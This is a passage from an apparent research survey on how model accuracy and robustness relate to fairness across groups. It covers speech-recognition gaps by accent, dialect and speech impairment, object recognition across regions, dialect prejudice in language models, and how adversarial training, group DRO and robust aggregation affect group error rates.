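| Whisper-large-v3 | 7.8% | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 |
| Granite-8B | 8.0% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.7% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 |

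Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups with all nine models. Every group's error rate was lowest with Qwen3-1.7B, the most accurate model, but switching to it from Whisper-large-v3 would cut errors by about 70% for white speakers and by less than 20% for Black speakers.

Whether that switch is fair depends on how the software is used. Someone dictating a letter benefits from fewer errors no matter how well the software works for other people. But Koenecke and colleagues warned that employers might use speech recognition to evaluate job interviews automatically. Applicants compete with one another, so a Black applicant could be worse off with the more accurate model.

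Measured fairness also depends on which groups are compared. Whisper-large-v3 looks almost perfectly fair in the table, but its error rate for Asian speakers was only 3.3%. Ginjala and colleagues divide the highest group error rate by the lowest, and by that measure Whisper-large-v3 (3.1) and Qwen3-1.7B (3.0) are about equally unfair.

On another dataset, OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3 had a lower overall error rate than the much smaller Whisper-small (11.0% compared with 16.6%), but a higher one for speakers with Indian accents (19.0% compared with 17.6%). The mid-sized Whisper did better than either for these speakers, at 13.2%. About half of the large model's errors for them were added words. It sometimes repeated a phrase many times, and sometimes made up a new sentence, such as turning a remark about growing "sea monkeys" into "go and see what happens". In the Qwen3 family, the larger model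 had a lower error rate for Indian accents (7.8% compared with 11.1%) and smaller differences between accents.

*Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) found a similar improvement when it tested models on speech paired with still pictures of faces. Without added noise, mWhisper-Flamingo had an error rate of 14.2% for US accents and 28.3% for Indian accents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 8.2% and 9.8%, a much smaller gap.

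Results from a few models can't show whether the industry as a whole is closing the gap. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 prominent speech recognition systems, released between October 2021 and November 2025, on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it compared a standard US or British accent with the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gaps ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points. Over the four years, the gap shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, which compares Irish with southern English speakers, the gap widened again in the most recent systems. The newest had a gap of about 9 points, the same as the average for the whole period.

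This is strong evidence that the gaps do not close by themselves, but weaker evidence that they are not closing at all. With only 16 systems, a statistical test can easily miss a gradual narrowing. The systems also come from different companies with different aims. For example, the largest setback came with a Meta model designed to cover more than a thousand languages, not to be the best at English. With that model, the error rate for English spoken by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, rose by 65 percentage points.

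When a newer system did worse than an older one, errors rose more on average for the minority accent than for the standard one in all eight sets, and significantly more in six. In one set, they rose by 11.8 points for the minority accent and 2.3 for the standard one. Metzger and colleagues attribute this to how developers test their systems. Of 61 benchmark tests in the systems' technical reports, only 12 accounted for accent diversity in any way. Developers will notice before release if a change harms recognition of mainstream US English, but they may miss the same harm to another accent.

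Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, used 10,036 recorded utterances from 223 African American speakers to measure how much speech recognition errors increase when a speaker leaves out "is" or "are" (as in "she happy") or shortens the end of a word ("tes'" for "test"). Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance more. Larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall, but the effect of the two dialect features did not consistently shrink. If other errors keep falling and these do not, speakers of African American English will have a growing share of the remaining errors.

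### Noise and silence

Ginjala and colleagues also tested robustness by adding noise, echo and silence to the recordings and by blanking out parts of them. When they blanked out 30% of the audio, the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups fell for every model. This didn't make the models fairer in any useful sense, because even the best got about a third of the words wrong, and error rates that are high for every group can't differ by a large multiple.

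Milder damage to the audio could widen the differences between accents. Qwen3-1.7B was the most robust model on average and had the smallest ratio between accents' error rates on clean recordings, at 1.8. With moderate background noise, its error rate for Indian accents rose from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian accents fell slightly, from 4.6% to 3.9%. The ratio rose to 3.0. A buyer who tested the model for fairness in a quiet room and for average accuracy in a noisy one would have missed this increase.

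Adding silence had the most extreme effect. When the researchers inserted a silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's error rate for African accents more than quadrupled, while the rate for Canadian accents barely changed. The ratio of the worst accent's error rate to the best accent's rose from 3.2 to 15. Real recordings often contain pauses, so this failure could easily occur in ordinary use.

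### Speech impairments

People whose speech is impaired may depend on voice control more than anyone, especially if they can't use a keyboard. Many have dysarthria, in which a condition such as cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease affects the muscles used for speaking. According to Zheng and colleagues, the lowest error rates researchers achieved fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech between 2008 and 2023, and by a factor of five for other speech. The ratio of the dysarthric error rate to the other therefore grew by two thirds, although the absolute gap must have shrunk unless the dysarthric rate was at most 20% higher in 2008.

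Commercial services now work well for mild dysarthria and badly for severe dysarthria. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight services in September 2025 on recordings of eight people. The leading services had error rates of 1% to 2% for the two speakers with mild dysarthria, but every service got more than half the words wrong for the four with severe dysarthria. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate for mild cases (0.9%) but not for severe ones (60.1%), partly because it sometimes transcribed severely impaired English as another language. Telling it to transcribe the English speech word for word lowered its error rate for severe cases to about 53%.

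Training on disabled people's speech reduces errors much more. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois, collects speech from people with Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and stroke. In its 2025 competition, Whisper-large-v2, the best existing model the organizers tried, had an error rate of 17.8%. The winning team trained an existing model further on the project's recordings and reached 8.1% on speakers who were not in its training data. Without such training, OpenAI's newer Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 22.8%, higher than that of Whisper-large-v2.

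The people with the most severe impairments can also gain the most from this kind of training. Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, trained a public model on about 950 hours of the project's recordings and tested it on 124 new speakers, grouped by how many errors a different model, Whisper, made on their speech. The table gives the share of characters, rather than words, that the trained model got wrong in sentences not in its training data.

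| Difficulty for Whisper | Before training | After training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| Moderate | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| Severe | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| Very severe | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The average improved, and both the absolute gap and the ratio between the mildest and most severe groups shrank, as the reliability view predicts. The success is still modest for the people in the last row, since software that gets three characters in ten wrong may be of little use to them. Nguyen and colleagues did not test how useful it was.

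Several of the many other changes tried on the model made no difference on average but made the results worse for slow or severely affected speakers. A team that looked only at the average would have seen no reason to reject these changes.

### Household objects around the world

For more than a decade, researchers measured progress in object recognition with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) asked whether models that did better on ImageNet were also more equally accurate across the world. They tested 98 models on two collections of household-object photos taken and labeled by local people: Dollar Street, with 38,000 images from 54 countries, and GeoDE, with 61,000 images from six regions. For each model, they subtracted its accuracy on images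 from Africa from its accuracy on images from Europe.

Average accuracy rose much less on the photographs in Dollar Street and GeoDE than on the usual tests. From the weakest model to the strongest, it increased by 19 percentage points on Dollar Street and 34 on GeoDE, compared with about 63 on three standard variations of ImageNet, which include sketches and objects in unusual positions.

On Dollar Street, accuracy improved almost twice as fast for European images as for African ones, and the accuracy gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. ResNets, an older family of models, had an average gap of 14.5 points. The best version of CLIP, a newer model that learns from pictures and their captions, had a gap of 17.0 points. On GeoDE, the corresponding gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points, but accuracy improved at similar rates for both regions,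 and the gap had no clear relation to progress on ImageNet.

A model that recognizes almost nothing has a small gap because it fails everywhere, just as the speech models did when most of the sound was missing. As such a model improves, the gap can grow before it eventually has to shrink, so the tripling on Dollar Street is less bad than it sounds. It is more worrying that the best models of the time still had a gap of 17 points, and that neither more training data nor larger models reduced it.

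General methods for making models more robust did not help much either. Of the five that Richards and colleagues tried, only AugMix, which trains a model on blends of distorted copies of each picture, narrowed the gap on both collections, and it did so slightly. The other four each narrowed it on one collection and widened it on the other.

Training on more representative pictures had a much larger effect. The researchers took a model trained on ImageNet and used part of Dollar Street to retrain only its last layer, which turns a picture's features into a label.

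| Test | Average accuracy, before and after | Gap between regions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 23.5%, then 76.8% | 17.1 points, then 5.5 |
| GeoDE | 65.4%, then 77.0% | 4.9 points, then 1.6 |

The gap shrank by about two thirds on both image collections. The GeoDE result is more convincing because the model's training included no pictures from that collection.

Richards and colleagues measured the gap only in percentage points, but the ratio for Dollar Street can be estimated by assuming that Europe and Africa were equally far from the average. The model's accuracy would then have been about 32% for Europe and 15% for Africa before retraining, and 80% and 74% afterward. On these estimates, European pictures were twice as likely as African ones to get the right label before retraining, but only 7% more likely afterward. The ratio of the error rates, however, was about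 1.3 both times. Whether the gap appears to close can therefore depend on whether the ratio compares successes or failures.

### Language models and dialect

Language models learn from huge collections of text in which African American English is rare. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that it makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in openly available collections. Common "quality" filters also remove it more often than they remove mainstream American English.

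Koenecke and colleagues found an effect of dialect in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model treats as reasonable continuations at each point, so a lower figure means better prediction. The phrase "he's a pastor" had a perplexity of 67, but "he a pastor", which is correct in African American English, had a perplexity of 305. On average over whole recordings, however, the model predicted Black speakers' words better than white speakers', probably in part because the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words. That average alone would not reveal the model's difficulty with the dialect.

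A model can also predict a dialect well and still treat its speakers unfairly. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested language models for open and hidden prejudice by asking them to complete sentences about a person. To test for open prejudice, they named the person's race in the prompt. To test for hidden prejudice, they only quoted something the person had said, in either African American English or standard American English, and asked the model to describe the speaker or suggest a job. Larger models were better at processing African American English and showed less open prejudice, but not less hidden prejudice.

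This is unequal treatment of like cases. A model could understand every word an applicant wrote and still suggest a less prestigious job because of the dialect. Standard accuracy tests would not detect this, and neither would asking the model for its opinion of Black people.

In a more recent example, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied models that decide which job applicants to interview. In simplified tests, telling a model not to discriminate removed differences by race and gender. When they added realistic context, such as a description of the company, the differences came back despite the instruction. The models favored Black and female applicants, which could expose an employer to a claim of disparate treatment just as a preference for white men could. The instruction's effect was not robust, and an employer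 who had only run a simple test would not have known.

Current models also answer some people's questions less accurately than others'. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports tests of two voice models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. The table shows the share of spoken questions each model got wrong.

| Speaker's accent | gpt-realtime-2 | gemini-3.1-flash-live |
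|---|---|---|
| General American | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| Indian English | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| Spanish | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| Mandarin | 11.9% | 10.2% |
| Absolute gap, highest and lowest | 5.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Ratio, highest to lowest | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Gemini is slightly more accurate for every accent and has a smaller absolute gap, but the ratio is the same. Microsoft's and Apple's transcription software differed in much the same way in 2020. A difference of five or six points is small compared with the gaps in those older transcripts, and probably tolerable for most everyday questions. It would matter more to someone who used such a model every day at work or to get medical information.

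### Why some gaps closed and others did not

Average performance improved in every comparison below, but the results for the worst-off group differed greatly. The last row uses the same estimate of European and African accuracy as before.

| Change | Worst-off group's errors | Absolute gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-small to Whisper-large-v3, Black and white speakers | Fell 45% | 8.1 points, then 0.8 | 1.8, then 1.1 |
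| Whisper-large-v3 to Qwen3-1.7B, Black and white speakers | Fell 18% | 0.8 points, then 5.7 | 1.1, then 3.0 |
| Whisper-small to Whisper-large-v3, Indian and US accents | Rose 8% | 6.1 points, then 11.5 | 1.5, then 2.5 |
| Training on impaired speech, very severe and mild | Fell 41% | 49.5 points, then 28.7 | 22, then 16 |
| Retraining on Dollar Street, Africa and Europe | Fell about 70% | 17.1 points, then 5.5 | 1.3, then 1.3 |

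These cases differ most clearly in their training data. In the last two rows, researchers added examples from the people or places that the model had performed badly on, and results for the worst-off group improved a great deal. In the first three, the models differed in size, design and general training data, and the results were unpredictable. For example, switching from a small Whisper model to a large one nearly closed the gap between Black and white speakers but almost doubled the gap between Indian and US accents.

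Adding data is not a complete solution, and some groups probably need more data than others to reach the same accuracy. In the 2025 competition, people with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training speech. Yet the top five teams reduced the error rate more for people with ALS (from 16.9% to an average of 7.4%) than for people with Parkinson's disease (from 17.1% to an average of 10.1%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that the speakers with ALS may have varied less. Mojarad and Tang also cite a study of Irish in which training data balanced between dialects still produced unequal results.

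Changing how a model represents speech can also help. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* describes a repair that lowered an older speech model's error rate for every accent in a test set, and most for the accent with the highest error rate. That accent's rate fell from 28.7% to 23.5%, while the rate for the best-recognized accent fell from 16.1% to 14.9%, so both the absolute gap and the ratio between them shrank.

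Whether a gap closes also depends on how close the system is to perfect. Once the best-served group has almost no errors left, as in the *Gender Shades* audits, it has little more to gain. Speech recognition may be approaching that point for Americans reading simple sentences. Qwen3-1.7B gets 2.8% of white speakers' words wrong and 8.5% of Black speakers' words, so a perfect successor could lower the error rate by only 2.8 percentage points for white speakers, compared with 8.5 for Black speakers. The models in these studies were much further from perfect on severe dysarthria and on photographs like those in Dollar Street, so progress could still favor the better-served group.

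Finally, developers tend to improve what they measure. They routinely test speech software on mainstream US English, and error rates for that dialect have stayed low from one system to the next. They can also easily notice insulting statements about racial groups and train models not to make them. Hidden prejudice against a dialect shows up only if someone gives the model the same message in two dialects and compares the answers. A developer who never runs that test has no reason to fix the prejudice, however capable the model becomes.

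## Robust training methods: when they narrow group gaps and when they widen them

Developers can train a model to withstand disturbances such as altered pixels, swapped words or a change in the mix of patients. Some of these methods have helped groups that are rare in the training data, the ones that should gain most if reliability brings fairness. But adversarial training, the best-known method, has tended to do most for the categories that a model already handled well.

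### How adversarial training works

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. Adversarial training prepares a model for this by training it on altered pictures. Its objective is

min<sub>*f*</sub> E[ max<sub>‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*</sub> *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *f* is the model, *x* an input, *y* the correct answer and *δ* an alteration no larger than *ε*. *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. Training alternates between two steps. The first searches for the alteration of each example that raises the loss most, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD makes a series of small changes that each raise the loss, and brings the total change back within *ε* if it goes over. The second step adjusts the model to lower the loss on the altered examples.

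The E stands for an average over all examples, so training can lower that average while results get worse for some examples. Suppose a model sorts items into two equally common classes by comparing one measurement with a cutoff. Measurements in class A follow a bell curve centered at 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Those in class B follow one centered at 4 with a standard deviation of 2, which makes B harder to classify. An attacker can shift any measurement by up to 1.

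| Cutoff with the fewest | Cutoff | Ordinary errors, A | Ordinary errors, B | Errors under attack, A | Errors under attack, B | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 1.66 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Errors under attack | 2.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The second cutoff is more robust on average, but it classifies class B less accurately, with or without an attack. Members of A lie closer together, so at first each small rise in the cutoff protects about twice as many members of A from the attacker as it exposes in B. The boundary therefore moves toward B, leaving more of B misclassified or close enough for the attacker to push across it.

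In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens to ordinary errors in a similar two-class setting. They also tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs split evenly into ten classes. An attacker could change the brightness of each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255. The table shows the two hardest and two easiest classes.

| Class | Ordinary errors before adversarial training | Ordinary errors after | Errors under attack after |
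|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Before adversarial training, the attack fooled the model every time. Training gave every class some protection, but cats gained the least and had the largest increase in errors on images that hadn't been attacked. On those images, the gap between the error rates for cats and cars tripled, from 9.5 percentage points to 28.7, although the ratio of the two rates fell slightly, from 6.3 to 5.7. The classes were the same size, so a shortage of cat pictures can't be the reason.

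Training against stronger attacks can make a model less robust on the classes where it was already weakest. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (2022), Ma, Wang and Liu trained the same network against attacks of four strengths, then tested each version against the same attack. Between the weakest and strongest training attacks, average accuracy under attack rose from 28.9% to 41.3%. Accuracy on ships rose from 34.2% to 62.4%, but accuracy on cats fell from 12.0% to 7.8% and accuracy on deer from 17.5% to 13.7%.

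### Classes of pictures and groups of people

More recent evidence on image models is less bleak for the weakest class. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 robust models on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. It scored each class based on the guaranteed minimum change an attacker must make to its pictures to alter the model's answer. On CIFAR-10, "cat" was the weakest class in 13 models and "dog" in the other 4. Models with higher average scores tended to have larger differences between classes. The next table shows average results for the four highest-scoring and the four lowest-scoring CIFAR-10 models.

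| Models | Average score | Strongest class | Weakest class | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four highest | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| Four lowest | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 4.4 |

The absolute gap is more than twice as large for the top models, but the ratio is smaller. The least protected class in the top models has more protection than the most protected class in the bottom ones. This differs from what Ma and colleagues found, perhaps because the 17 models differ in design and training data as well as in the strength of their training. The scores are also only a rough guide to performance under real attack, with a rank correlation of 0.66. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, two of the five models gave at least one class essentially no guaranteed protection.

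The results for cats and ships do not show that adversarial training discriminates against people, because a class such as "cat" is one of the answers a model can give. When the boundary moves toward cats, the model labels fewer images "cat" and misclassifies more cats. A group such as women includes people for whom the right answer is yes and people for whom it is no, so moving a cutoff would help some women and hurt others. The results therefore apply to groups of people only by analogy, and the analogy is closest when one answer is much rarer in one group.

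Groups of people can, however, start out at different distances from the boundary. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this *robustness bias*. For a group *g* and a distance *τ*, they measure

|P(*d*(*x*) > *τ* | *x* in *g*, correctly classified) − P(*d*(*x*) > *τ* | *x* not in *g*, correctly classified)|

where *d*(*x*) is the distance from a person's data to the nearest boundary. Two models can both be perfectly accurate and still differ on this measure. In an invented example, the same small disturbance flips the answers for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of another.

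Nanda and colleagues then trained several networks to guess people's age group from photographs. In all the models, faces labeled Black tended to lie closer to the decision boundary and faces labeled Asian further from it. Blurring the photographs could therefore cause more mistakes about Black people, even if a model was equally accurate for every group on clear ones. However, distances in large networks are hard to measure. In a simple model where the researchers could calculate exact distances, attack-based estimates correctly identified the more robust group in 125 of 151 comparisons, and another method did so in only 101. The networks also had ordinary training, so the study doesn't show how adversarial training would have affected the differences between groups.

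### A direct test on income data

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (November 2026), Rivas and Frank tested how adversarial training affects groups of people. They used 45,222 records from the census income data from earlier experiments, and trained models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, without sex as an input. The models were a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a small neural network. The attacker could change six numbers in each record, including age, years of education and weekly hours of work, by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

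Their main measure of fairness was the parity gap, the share of men the model predicts to be high earners minus the share of women. They also reported the gap in true positive rates, again men's minus women's. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on high earners and its accuracy on everyone else. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy, ordinary data and under attack | Parity gap, ordinary data | Parity gap, under attack | True positive gap, ordinary data |
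|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ordinary | 76.5%, 64.1% | 18.95 points | 23.85 | 12.2 |
| Logistic, adversarial | 74.0%, 71.9% | 18.48 | 19.18 | 17.3 |
| Logistic, adversarial with parity constraint | 69.1%, 67.3% | 9.13 | 9.17 | −3.0 |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3%, 62.8% | 18.64 | 24.22 | 8.0 |
| Network, adversarial | 77.5%, 74.2% | 18.30 | 18.89 | 8.7 |
| Network, adversarial with parity constraint | 74.3%, 71.1% | 10.04 | 9.59 | −8.7 |

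With ordinary training, the attack widened the parity gap by 4.9 points for the logistic model and 5.6 for the network. Adversarial training reduced that widening by 86% and 90%, respectively. This improves fairness for anyone who expects attacks or noisy records. But adversarial training barely changed the gap on ordinary data, which fell from 18.95 to 18.48 points for the logistic model and from 18.64 to 18.30 for the network.

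That gap did not come from an attack, so there was little reason to expect a defense against attacks to remove it. Even a perfect predictor would have a parity gap of about 20 points, because men's and women's base rates differ by that much. A developer who wants a smaller gap has to make that a separate goal.

Rivas and Frank did so by limiting the difference between the average probabilities the model gives to men and women. The version in the table allows a difference of about 12 points during training. It cut the parity gap roughly in half, but mostly by predicting high earnings for fewer men. In the logistic model, the share of men labeled high earners fell from 24.9% to 16.5%, while the share of women rose only from 6.4% to 7.3%.

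The constraint also reversed which sex had the higher true positive rate. Without it, the logistic model correctly identified 57.6% of high-earning men and 40.2% of high-earning women. With it, the model identified 41.8% of the men and 44.8% of the women. That 3-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so the two rates may be about equal. The network's reversal, to 8.7 points in women's favor, is more convincing. With the tightest constraint, the logistic model's parity gap under attack shrank to 0.25 points, but the true positive rate was about 20 points higher for women, and balanced accuracy fell to 59%.

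### What an unchanged parity gap can hide

Rivas and Frank give an identity that explains how one fairness measure can improve while another gets worse. A model flags a share *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR of any group, where *p* is the group's base rate and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. Subtracting the women's share from the men's and rearranging gives

parity gap = *p*<sub>m</sub>(TPR<sub>m</sub> − TPR<sub>w</sub>) + (1 − *p*<sub>m</sub>)(FPR<sub>m</sub> − FPR<sub>w</sub>) + (*p*<sub>m</sub> − *p*<sub>w</sub>)(TPR<sub>w</sub> − FPR<sub>w</sub>)

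where m stands for men and w for women. The first term comes from unequal true positive rates, the second from unequal false positive rates and the third from unequal base rates. Because the terms can offset one another, a parity gap of zero is compatible with any difference in true positive rates, even 100 points.

With base rates of 31% for men and 11% for women, the identity splits the logistic model's gap on ordinary data approximately as follows.

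| Source of the parity gap | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With parity constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rates | 3.8 points | 5.4 | −0.9 |
| False positive rates | 5.7 | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Base rates | 9.5 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| Total | 18.9 | 18.5 | 9.1 |

Adversarial training barely changed the total because two changes nearly canceled out. The difference in true positive rates contributed more, while the difference in base rates contributed less because the model correctly identified fewer of the high-earning women. Its true positive rate fell from 61.6% to 57.6% for men and from 49.4% to 40.2% for women. This widened the gap from 12.2 to 17.4 percentage points, so the logistic model became less fair on ordinary data by the standard of equal opportunity.

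High-earning women may have been in the same position as the cats. High earners are the rarer class in this dataset, and the model already had more trouble recognizing the women among them. But the evidence is weak, because the true positive gap varied by more than four points between runs and grew by less than one point for the network. Rivas and Frank do cite a 2021 study of the same dataset in which adversarial training increased a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds.

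The experiment is also limited to one dataset and two small models. The attack used in training could move each number by at most 0.1 standard deviations, so the models never trained against the strongest attack in the test. Some attacked records were unrealistic because an attacker could change the years of education without changing the recorded qualification. The experiment did not include a version with the parity constraint but no adversarial training, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the final result.

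### Training against swapped words

Text classifiers provide the clearest case of a robustness method making errors more equal. Websites use these classifiers to find toxic comments, but the classifiers often flag harmless comments that mention gay people or other groups. *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (Pruksachatkun, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tried *certified robustness* as a remedy. A model has this property for a sentence if no combination of permitted word substitutions, mostly near-synonyms, can change the model's answer.

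The study used two training methods. Interval bound propagation calculates an upper limit on the loss across all permitted word substitutions, then trains the model on a mixture of the ordinary loss and this limit. SAFER replaces words at random during training, so that the model learns to give the same answer to many versions of a sentence. Neither method requires information about which group a comment mentions.

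To measure unfairness in toxic comment classification, the researchers took the difference between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, did the same for true positive rates, and added up all the differences. A total of zero would mean equalized odds. For models that guess people's occupations from their biographies, they compared only the true positive rates for men and women.

| Task and robust method | Unfairness, ordinary training | Unfairness, robust training |
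|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, interval bounds | 0.508 | 0.184 |
| Toxic comments, SAFER | 0.553 | 0.286 |
| Biographies, interval bounds | 0.131 | 0.127 |
| Biographies, SAFER | 0.148 | 0.134 |

Unfairness fell by about half or more for toxic comments and slightly for biographies. On toxic comments, both robust methods did better than any of the three fairness methods tested with the first model. Combining a robust method with a fairness method sometimes reduced unfairness further. For example, using interval bounds and giving extra weight to selected comments lowered unfairness on toxic comments to 0.165.

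A plausible reason is that the models stopped relying on words that identify a group. The researchers examined 488 comments that the ordinary model wrongly flagged and the robust one did not. Gendered words appeared among the five most influential words 37 times for the ordinary model and 23 times for the robust one. This selection favors the explanation because it includes only comments where robust training fixed the mistake.

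The improvement had a price, since accuracy on biographies fell by four to five percentage points.

### Training against shortcuts in X-rays

A model can fail in a new setting because it learned a shortcut. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays might treat signs of a male body as evidence of pneumonia if most of the pneumonia patients in its training data were men. It would then miss pneumonia more often in women and wrongly diagnose it more often in healthy men, and its overall performance would change with the mix of patients.

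Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, showed that robustness and fairness coincide in this situation. Let *r*<sub>*vy*</sub> be a model's average loss for patients of sex *v* whose true condition is *y*. Its overall loss is

*R* = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> P(*y*) [ P(*v* = 0 | *y*) *r*<sub>0*y*</sub> + P(*v* = 1 | *y*) *r*<sub>1*y*</sub> ]

If the scores satisfy equalized odds, men and women with the same condition have the same average loss, so *r*<sub>0*y*</sub> = *r*<sub>1*y*</sub>. Changing the proportions of men and women then doesn't change the overall loss.

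For example, suppose a model misses pneumonia in 30% of the men who have it and 10% of the women. It misses 26% of all cases when men make up four fifths of the pneumonia patients, and 14% when they make up one fifth. If it missed 18% of cases in each sex, it would miss 18% overall whatever the proportion of men.

Makar and D'Amour also prove that, among models whose loss is unaffected by such changes, the best one satisfies equalized odds. Developers who aim for stability should therefore get fairness too. In experiments on X-rays, methods designed for robustness often came closer to equalized odds than methods designed specifically to achieve it.

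The proof assumes that the disease affects how the image looks, and that it does so in much the same way in both groups. The first assumption fails when the input causes the outcome, as when a model predicts heart disease from environmental risks. Makar and D'Amour give heart traces of children and adults as a case where the second fails, because the same condition looks very different at different ages. The result also doesn't extend to demographic parity, which conflicts with this kind of robustness.

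### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach is to train directly for the group with the highest loss. In 2019, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues applied *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), which prepares a model for the worst case among several possible populations, to groups in the training data. Their method, group DRO, has the objective

min<sub>*f*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> E[ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) | group *g* ]

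The maximum here is over groups, rather than over alterations to each input as in adversarial training. The algorithm keeps a weight *q*<sub>*g*</sub> for each group. After each round, it multiplies the weight by exp(*ηR*<sub>*g*</sub>), where *R*<sub>*g*</sub> is the group's current loss and *η* sets how fast the weights change, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then trains the model on the weighted average of the groups' losses. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.2 and 0.6, then with *η* = 1 the second group has 88% of the weight after five rounds.

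Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and developers often lack these labels. The stroke-diagnosis system in *FAST-CAD* (2025), for example, uses Group DRO updates with 12 groups, so its developers had to know each patient's group. The method doesn't protect unlabeled groups. It also can't reduce the part of a group's error that Chen and colleagues call noise, so it may keep increasing a group's weight without any benefit.

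Ordinary methods can do as well as specialized fairness and robustness methods on tabular data. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight datasets, including census and COMPAS data, using more than 340,000 combinations of settings. It divided each dataset into four groups by two characteristics, usually race and sex. Ensembles of decision trees with no special training for fairness or robustness matched or beat the specialized methods on overall accuracy, accuracy for the worst-off group and the gap between groups. A specialized method had better accuracy for the worst-off group on only two datasets. On three of the largest datasets, XGBoost, a popular tree method, was significantly more accurate than group DRO both overall and for the worst-off group.

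This supports the view that good engineering is enough, at least for tabular data. But it doesn't show that group DRO is useless. Group DRO needs a model it can adjust in small steps, such as a neural network, and neural networks tend to do worse than tree-based models on tabular data whatever their training objective.

Which group counts as worst-off also depends on the performance measure. In the income data, a model that predicted low earnings for everyone would be correct for 89% of women and 69% of men, so men would be the worst-off group by accuracy. Training for worst-group accuracy could therefore help men, even though Rivas and Frank's ordinary models missed a larger share of high earners among women than among men.

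### Discarding unusual updates

Some defenses can harm a minority by ignoring its data. In *federated learning*, a company trains one model across many users' phones. Each phone computes an update from its own data and sends only the update to a server, which averages the updates. Because a saboteur could send a harmful update, the server may use *robust aggregation*, a rule that limits the influence of extreme updates. The rule might take the median, or drop the highest and lowest values before averaging the rest.

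An honest user with unusual data can look just like a saboteur. Suppose 100 phones are training a speech model. Ninety belong to speakers of a common dialect, and their updates would raise one of the model's settings by 1. The other ten belong to speakers of a rarer dialect, and theirs would lower it by 2.

| Rule | Change to the setting |
|---|---|
| Plain average | +0.70 |
| Drop the 5 highest and 5 lowest | +0.83 |
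| Drop the 10 highest and 10 lowest | +1.00 |
| Median | +1.00 |

Under the last two rules, speakers of the rarer dialect have no influence. Dropping fewer updates would give some of them influence, but it would also let in more saboteurs. Real updates contain many thousands of values and overlap more than the ones in this example, so the harm would usually be less extreme. The harm would be greatest for small groups whose data differs most from everyone else's, which are often the groups the model already serves worst.

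### When fairness constraints weaken robustness

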